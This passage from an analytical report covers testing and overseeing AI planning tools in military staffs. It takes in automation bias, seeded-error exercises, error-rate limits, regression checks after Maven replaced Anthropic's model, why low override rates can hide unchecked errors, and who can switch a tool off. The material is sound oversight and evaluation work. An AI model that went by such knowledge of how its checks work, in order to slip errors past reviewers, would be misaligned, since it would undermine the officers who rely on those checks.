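That strategy makes sense only if low-confidence advice is wrong most of the time. In a choice between two plans, an officer with no other information should follow the recommendation unless its chance of being right, p, is below 50%. In a table of three plans where only one is right, the officer should leave the top row only if each of the other two is more likely to be right:

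(1 − p) ÷ 2 > p

This requires p to be below one third. An officer who can check the plan should usually do that before rejecting it.

Confidence labels can help a staff with limited time decide which plans to check. Suppose a tool labels 75 of 100 plans "high confidence", and 3 of those are faulty. It labels the other 25 "low confidence", and 10 of those are faulty. If the staff can check only 25 plans, checking the low-confidence ones would cover 10 of the 13 faulty plans, while checking 25 at random would cover about 3.

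The benefit disappears if the tool can't distinguish its good plans from its bad ones. The language models that reviewed their own software repairs were barely better than chance at distinguishing good repairs from bad. Labels based on such estimates would direct the staff to plans picked almost at random and give them unjustified confidence in the rest. Testers should therefore measure how well the confidence figures separate good plans from bad before they test how officers react to the labels.

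### Asking for the officer's own plan first

The earlier trials recorded an officer's choice before showing the advice, so that researchers could measure how much the advice changed it. A headquarters could make this step routine, in the hope that officers who have already worked through the problem will notice more when they see the advice.

The first flight-planning problem shows how this might work. All 30 pilots decided to fly north of the storm. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 chose the one it proposed, which passed close to the forecast storm. Most of them had judged it on a map of the whole country. The other ten pilots drew their own routes and had to pick each leg, so they zoomed in on the point where the path came near the storm and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Only two of them chose the same route as the computer, and six stayed farther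 north.

All these routes were reasonable, so the result concerns what pilots noticed, not who chose better. Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is a shallow label for the difference, because the screen led only one group to look at the detail. They designed both the screens and the weather but did not predict the effect in this problem. Planning a convoy leg by leg may similarly lead an officer to look up the bridge's limit.

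But the pilots who drew their own routes never received a suggestion, so the experiment tested planning without advice. Planning before receiving advice may work differently. It could combine the pilot's caution with the computer's ability to find an efficient path, or it could lead people to defend a worse plan of their own. The three-group trial described earlier would show which happens.

Writing an outline plan first can take many hours for each bad choice it prevents. Suppose each plan takes an officer 15 minutes and cuts the acceptance of faulty top rows from 40% to 10%, the difference between the extreme groups in the storm problem. Over 100 missions, the officers would spend 25 hours on these plans. If the tool's top row is faulty 5% of the time, this would prevent 1.5 bad choices, or nearly 17 hours of planning for each. If the top row is faulty 25% of the time, the figure falls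 to about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

A shorter version might be enough. Officers could spend two minutes writing down the two facts most likely to stop the mission, then look for those facts in the tool's plan. If this worked only half as well as the longer version, preventing each bad choice would take about 4.4 hours with the better tool. A trial can include both versions.

### Giving one officer the job of objecting

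A staff can also assign one officer to argue against the top-ranked option. This guards against several people each assuming that someone else has checked the plan. It also gives a junior officer permission to criticise an option that the commander seems to like.

An officer assigned to criticize plans will object to every one, so an objection alone is not evidence of a fault, and the staff has to judge its content. A useful rule is that the critic must name a fact that would change the ranking and show where to find it. For example, "the bridge limit on page 3 is below the weight of a loaded truck" would count, but "the road looks risky" would not.

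Testers should count the sound plans that the critic leads the staff to reject, as well as the faulty ones. Suppose a critic raises the share of faulty top-ranked plans that the staff rejects from 40% to 70%, but also raises the share of sound ones it rejects from 5% to 15%. If 20 of 100 top-ranked plans are faulty, the staff rejects 6 more faulty plans and 8 more sound ones. If 40 are faulty, it rejects 12 more faulty plans and 6 more sound ones. Rejecting a sound plan does little harm if the next option is nearly as good, so testers should compare the regret from accepting faulty plans with the regret from rejecting sound ones.

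They should also separate the effect of the critic's role from that of the extra time. If the critic works for 15 minutes and a staff of four then discusses the objections for five, the routine takes 35 person-minutes. For a fair comparison, other staffs should get the same 35 person-minutes to check the table without a critic. If they do as well, the headquarters needs more checking time rather than a special role.

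### Training officers on the tool's failures

Parasuraman and colleagues cite research suggesting that neither expertise nor urging people to be accountable reduces automation bias. If that holds for planning staffs, lecturing officers about over-reliance will probably do little to reduce it. The West Point experiment included no training, so it can't settle the question.

Practice with a failing tool may work better, because officers learn what a failure looks like. Ordinary practice may not provide one. If the tool's top row is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that an officer completes 20 missions without meeting an error is:

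0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Instructors therefore have to seed errors, as testers do, and decide when the first one appears. In the experiment with the information button, everyone completed 50 trials with a faultless program before using the one that was wrong 20% of the time. That may have taught participants to stop checking, but nobody can tell from the results, because every participant used the programs in the same order. To find out, testers could show half the officers an error in their first few missions and the other half none until later.

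Users who see failures can also learn to distrust good recommendations along with bad ones. In the experiment by Frame and colleagues, trust fell over the four maps whether or not the programs were accurate. Training that lowers trust in every recommendation lowers both H and F and may leave d′ unchanged.

To see what officers have learned, testers can train them on one kind of fault, such as a weak bridge, and then test them on three sets of tables. One set contains weak bridges, another contains a fault they have not practised, such as a double-booked truck, and the third has no faults. Officers who catch only the weak bridges have learned to check for that one fault. Officers who reject more tables in all three sets have become more suspicious without getting better at telling faulty tables from sound ones. The trial also needs a comparison group that spends the same time practising with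 a tool that doesn't fail.

Training should sometimes increase reliance. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who are told to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the aircraft's computer handles it more safely. She argues that armed forces are well placed to manage over-reliance because they control their users' training, procedures and doctrine. Her essay reports no measured effect.

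For a planning tool, a similar instruction might tell officers to accept its fuel arithmetic but look up every bridge limit themselves. A one-time, hour-long training session with seeded errors would take 40 officers a total of 40 hours. A 15-minute routine before every mission would take as much time after 160 missions. The training saves time only if its effect lasts, so testers should give the officers another set of faulty tables a few months later.

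## Deciding whether the tool is fit for use and checking it afterwards

After these tests, a headquarters knows roughly how often the tool's options are invalid, how far off its estimates are, and how many of its mistakes officers catch. Somebody still has to decide whether the tool is good enough, and they can approve it for some uses and not others. A commander might accept it for convoys on well-mapped roads but not for sea movements, or let it check the staff's plans but not rank its own.

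### Setting a limit for each kind of error

Testers should agree on the limits before they see the results, because once the money is spent, 94% can start to seem close enough to 95%. Each limit should depend on how much harm the error does. For example, the limit should be stricter for missing a weak bridge, which staff may discover only when the first truck is on it, than for double-booking a truck, which staff usually notice at the depot and which causes a delay of a few hours.

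Let L be the average loss per mission that the commander will accept from one kind of error, h the loss each time such an error gets through, and m the share of these errors that officers miss. The tool's rate for that error, e, should then satisfy:

e ≤ L ÷ (m × h)

Suppose L is $2,000. If a double-booked truck costs $20,000 and officers miss half of these errors, the limit is 20%. If a truck on a weak bridge costs $1 million and officers miss a fifth of these errors, the limit is 1%.

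Testers estimate m from trials with seeded errors, and the estimate is uncertain. If officers missed 8 of 40 seeded bridge errors, the 95% interval for m is 11% to 35%. A cautious tester would use 35%, which lowers the limit for bridge errors to about 0.6%.

Commanders may reasonably refuse to put a dollar value on errors that could kill people. They can instead set a maximum rate for such errors, after asking how often the staff makes the same error without the tool.

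A single average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a tool's top-ranked course of action is valid in 970 of 1,000 test missions, the same 97% that the Air Force reported for its best DASH-3 tool. Fifty of the missions involve a weak bridge, and the top-ranked course sends trucks over it in 25 of them. The tool meets a 95% minimum for overall validity despite failing half the missions with the worst hazard in the test. Each dangerous kind of error therefore needs its own limit, and good results elsewhere should not make up for exceeding it.

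### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a tool produces no invalid option in 100 independent cases. Its true error rate could still be about 3%, because a tool with that rate would get through 100 cases without an error about 5% of the time:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

To support a claim of a rate under 1% with the same confidence, testers need about 300 clean cases, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is also about 0.05. They can estimate the highest plausible rate by dividing 3 by the number of clean cases.

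A test can also allow a few errors if it is longer. The table gives the number of cases needed for 95% confidence.

| Invalid options allowed | Cases for a claim of under 5% | Cases for a claim of under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 299 cases, find one error and then extend the test to 473, they give the tool a second chance to pass. A tool with a true error rate of exactly 1% would then pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

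Good tools can fail these tests too. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. With 773 cases and three errors allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 46%. To pass reliably, a tool needs an error rate well below the limit.

Options from the same table are not independent cases. If the correlation between them is 0.5, 300 options from 100 missions provide about as much information as 150 independent options. If testers find no errors in the 300, they can claim an error rate under 2%, but not under 1%.

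At eight seconds each, the software can run 300 missions in 40 minutes, and an expert who spends two minutes per plan can check the top-ranked plan for each mission in ten hours. Finding the right missions is harder. If 5% of ordinary missions involve a weak bridge, testers would need about 6,000 ordinary missions to get 300 that do. They can write 300 such missions instead, but the missions have to differ in more than the bridge's name.

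### What a test result covers

A clean result applies only to missions like those in the test. Suppose 300 clean cases on flat ground support a claim of under 1%, and a tenth of future missions will be in mountains. The test puts no limit on the error rate in mountains, so the overall rate could be as high as:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

The tool is unlikely to fail on every mountain mission, but only a test in mountains can establish how often it does.

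The people using the tool are part of the test conditions. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, describes developmental testing as a way to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements. In operational testing, ordinary users carry out realistic missions with the system. A tool that returns valid tables for its developers may do worse when a tired officer enters the mission details.

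The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, DOT&E, judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Reasons for the shortfalls included early fielding without operational testing, too little data, and test systems that differed from the ones troops received. Most of the systems were aircraft, ships, weapons and vehicles, so the proportions are weak evidence about planning software. But differences between the tested and fielded versions are a particular danger for software, which can change between the test and the first day of use.

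Some changes affect the tool's options, while others affect how officers use them. The table suggests what to repeat after each.

| Change | What may go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New theatre | Roads, weather and suppliers differ from those in the test | Validity, completeness and estimates on local missions |
| New data feed | Late, missing or differently measured data misleads the tool | The facts behind each option, with some data late or missing on purpose |
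| Replaced language model | Any output may change, including the kinds of mistake | Everything about the tool, then a short trial with officers |
| New screen or ranking rule | Officers rely on the table more or less than before | The ranking and the trial with officers |
| New group of users | They have less training or less time to check | The trial with officers |

Trust can also carry over from one version to the next. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite a study in which drivers carried their trust in a more capable automated system over to others that may have been less capable. They also describe a recall of two million Tesla cars in December 2023. A software update changed the alerts that keep drivers attentive, but drivers received only an optional written summary and no training. An officer who learned on a good model may trust its replacement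 before anyone has tested it.

A full test after every minor update would be impractical. Testers can keep a fixed set of missions that they run overnight after each update, and save the full test for larger changes. They should hide some missions from the developers, who could otherwise tune the tool to the fixed set.

### Maven's growth in 2026

Maven Smart System, built by the US software company Palantir, has gone through several of these changes in one year. It combines data such as satellite images, intelligence reports and supply records for the US military. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, it lets users weigh response options and track outcomes without switching systems. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a component that proposes which weapons platforms and munitions to assign to each target. Maven therefore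 does some of the same work as an option table.

Maven began in 2017 as a project to analyse drone imagery. According to ExecutiveGov, its uses now include logistics, supply chains and force readiness. Good results in recognising vehicles from the air would not be evidence that it can estimate when a convoy will arrive.

In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record by the end of September. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, says the letter also moved oversight to the Pentagon's AI office and future contracting to the Army. A programme of record has stable, long-term funding, but the status does not certify that a system's recommendations are correct.

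The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). At least half of the September users had therefore been using the system for less than nine months. Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in March, so the two counts probably use different definitions.

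The Marine Corps widened access to the Maven Smart System further on 1 October. Its earlier licence covered only certain commands on one secret network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The new one covers units at every level, including the reserves, on any network they are authorised to use. When the service announced the change, its updated implementation plan was still to come (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). A trial with experienced staff officers would be a poor guide to how these new users will treat the system's advice.

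Wide use does not prove quality either. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), an official describes ordering staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, a separate set of military AI tools, but a similar order would raise any tool's user count regardless of its quality.

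### Replacing the model inside Maven

By early 2026, Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that commanders then had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

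MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a California judge sided with Anthropic in August over broader federal restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain designation in September. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

Maven's users now get answers from different models. In March, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, reported that Maven used several prompts and workflows built with Claude. One source expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. In the air-mission simulations described earlier, plans from one recent model succeeded in 49% of runs, and plans from another succeeded in 3%.

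Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that Maven had made the switch "months ago". He said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

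Both men may be right, but preference and speed don't measure validity, and Sankar was describing his own company's product. "No operational impact" could also mean that nobody noticed the impact. If officers miss most of a new model's mistakes, the headquarters will see little change at first.

A better check would give both models the same missions. Suppose the old model produces a valid top row in 950 of 1,000 missions and the new one in 955. This small improvement may combine 35 fixed failures with 30 new ones, 25 of which may involve weak bridges. Officers who had learned to look for the old model's mistakes would be checking the wrong things. Testers can make this comparison only if they saved the old model's answers or can still run it, so they should save its answers to a fixed set of missions before replacing it.

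Sankar said users who build applications on the platform can choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and others such as Nvidia's Nemotron. This keeps the military from depending on one supplier, a dependence Michael called a mistake, but it also multiplies the testing. Four models and three types of mission make 12 combinations, and showing an error rate under 1% for each would take about 3,600 clean cases in total. Every option table should at least list the model and version that produced it.

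### What is public about Maven's testing

DOT&E's annual report has no chapter on Maven, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tested it. The report covers the year to September 2025, before Feinberg's letter, and many of the 173 systems the office oversaw have no chapter. Test results may also be classified. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that two members of Congress have asked the defence secretary to justify steep cuts to the office and his decision to classify its formerly public weapons reports.

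Public claims about Maven mostly concern its number of users, speed and volume. To judge its recommendations, an outside evaluator would need the validity rate for each type of mission, the rule for scoring validity, and the model version in use at the time.

*Coalition Operations* (September 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that NATO's version of Maven received initial security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year. The process can take 18 months on US networks. Security accreditation concerns the protection of networks and data. An accredited tool could still recommend sending a convoy over a weak bridge, so a commander who hears that a tool has "approval" should ask what the approval covered.

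### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Once a tool is in service, the easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of missions in which officers reject the top-ranked option. A low rate may mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it. Let e be the tool's error rate, c the share of its errors that officers catch, and f the share of sound options that they reject. Then:

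override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The table compares two fictional headquarters.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's error rate (e) | 2% | 20% |
| Errors that officers catch (c) | 90% | 10% |
| Sound options that officers reject (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Missions in which officers accept a faulty option | 0.2% | 18% |

The override rates are identical, but South accepts faulty options 90 times as often.

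Recording officers' first judgements helps to tell the two apart. In a random tenth of missions, officers record their own choice before the table appears. Suppose that in 100 such missions, North's officers initially disagree with the tool 12 times and override it three times, while South's disagree 35 times and also override it three times. South's officers have then given way in 32 missions and North's in nine.

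Deferring to the tool was sensible if its plan was better. An expert who doesn't know which plan came from the tool can compare the two plans in each of the 32 missions. If the tool's plan is better in 28, South's officers were right to defer, but if it is better in only 16, they would have done as well choosing between the plans at random.

Seeding errors in exercises can reveal mistakes that first judgements miss because the officer and the tool share them, such as the same wrong fuel figure. With 20 seeded errors, North's officers would catch about 18 and South's about two, a difference too large to be due to chance. Testers should not seed errors in real operations, where a faulty plan could reach the convoy. Officers may be more alert in an exercise, so the result probably overestimates how many errors they catch at work.

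The exercise result also helps to estimate the tool's error rate in service. If experts find that 2% of South's missions ended in a justified override, and South's officers catch 10% of errors, the tool is wrong in about 20% of missions there. If 1.8% of North's missions ended in a justified override, and its officers catch 90% of errors, the error rate there is 2%.

A low override rate is poor evidence that a tool's recommendations are good if the person reviewing them has little time. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If that person reviewed every strike separately, they would have about 14 seconds for each.

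### Auditing accepted options

Because override records leave out the errors that nobody caught, an independent expert should also check a random sample of the options that officers accepted. Suppose an update raises the share of accepted options that are faulty from 1% to 5%. The expert would need to check 59 accepted options to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is faulty. At ten a week, that takes about six weeks, which is one reason to rerun the fixed missions immediately after an update.

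One faulty option in such an audit doesn't prove that the tool has become worse. If 1% of its options were still faulty, the expert would find at least one in 59 checks about 45% of the time. The headquarters can keep counting errors if they are minor, but after a serious one, such as an error involving a weak bridge, it should stop using the tool on that type of mission until someone has found the cause.

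The headquarters should decide in advance which officer can order staff to stop using the tool, and give that officer a way to switch it off without waiting for the vendor. Staff also need regular practice at planning by hand, because they will be reluctant to switch the tool off if they can't work without it.
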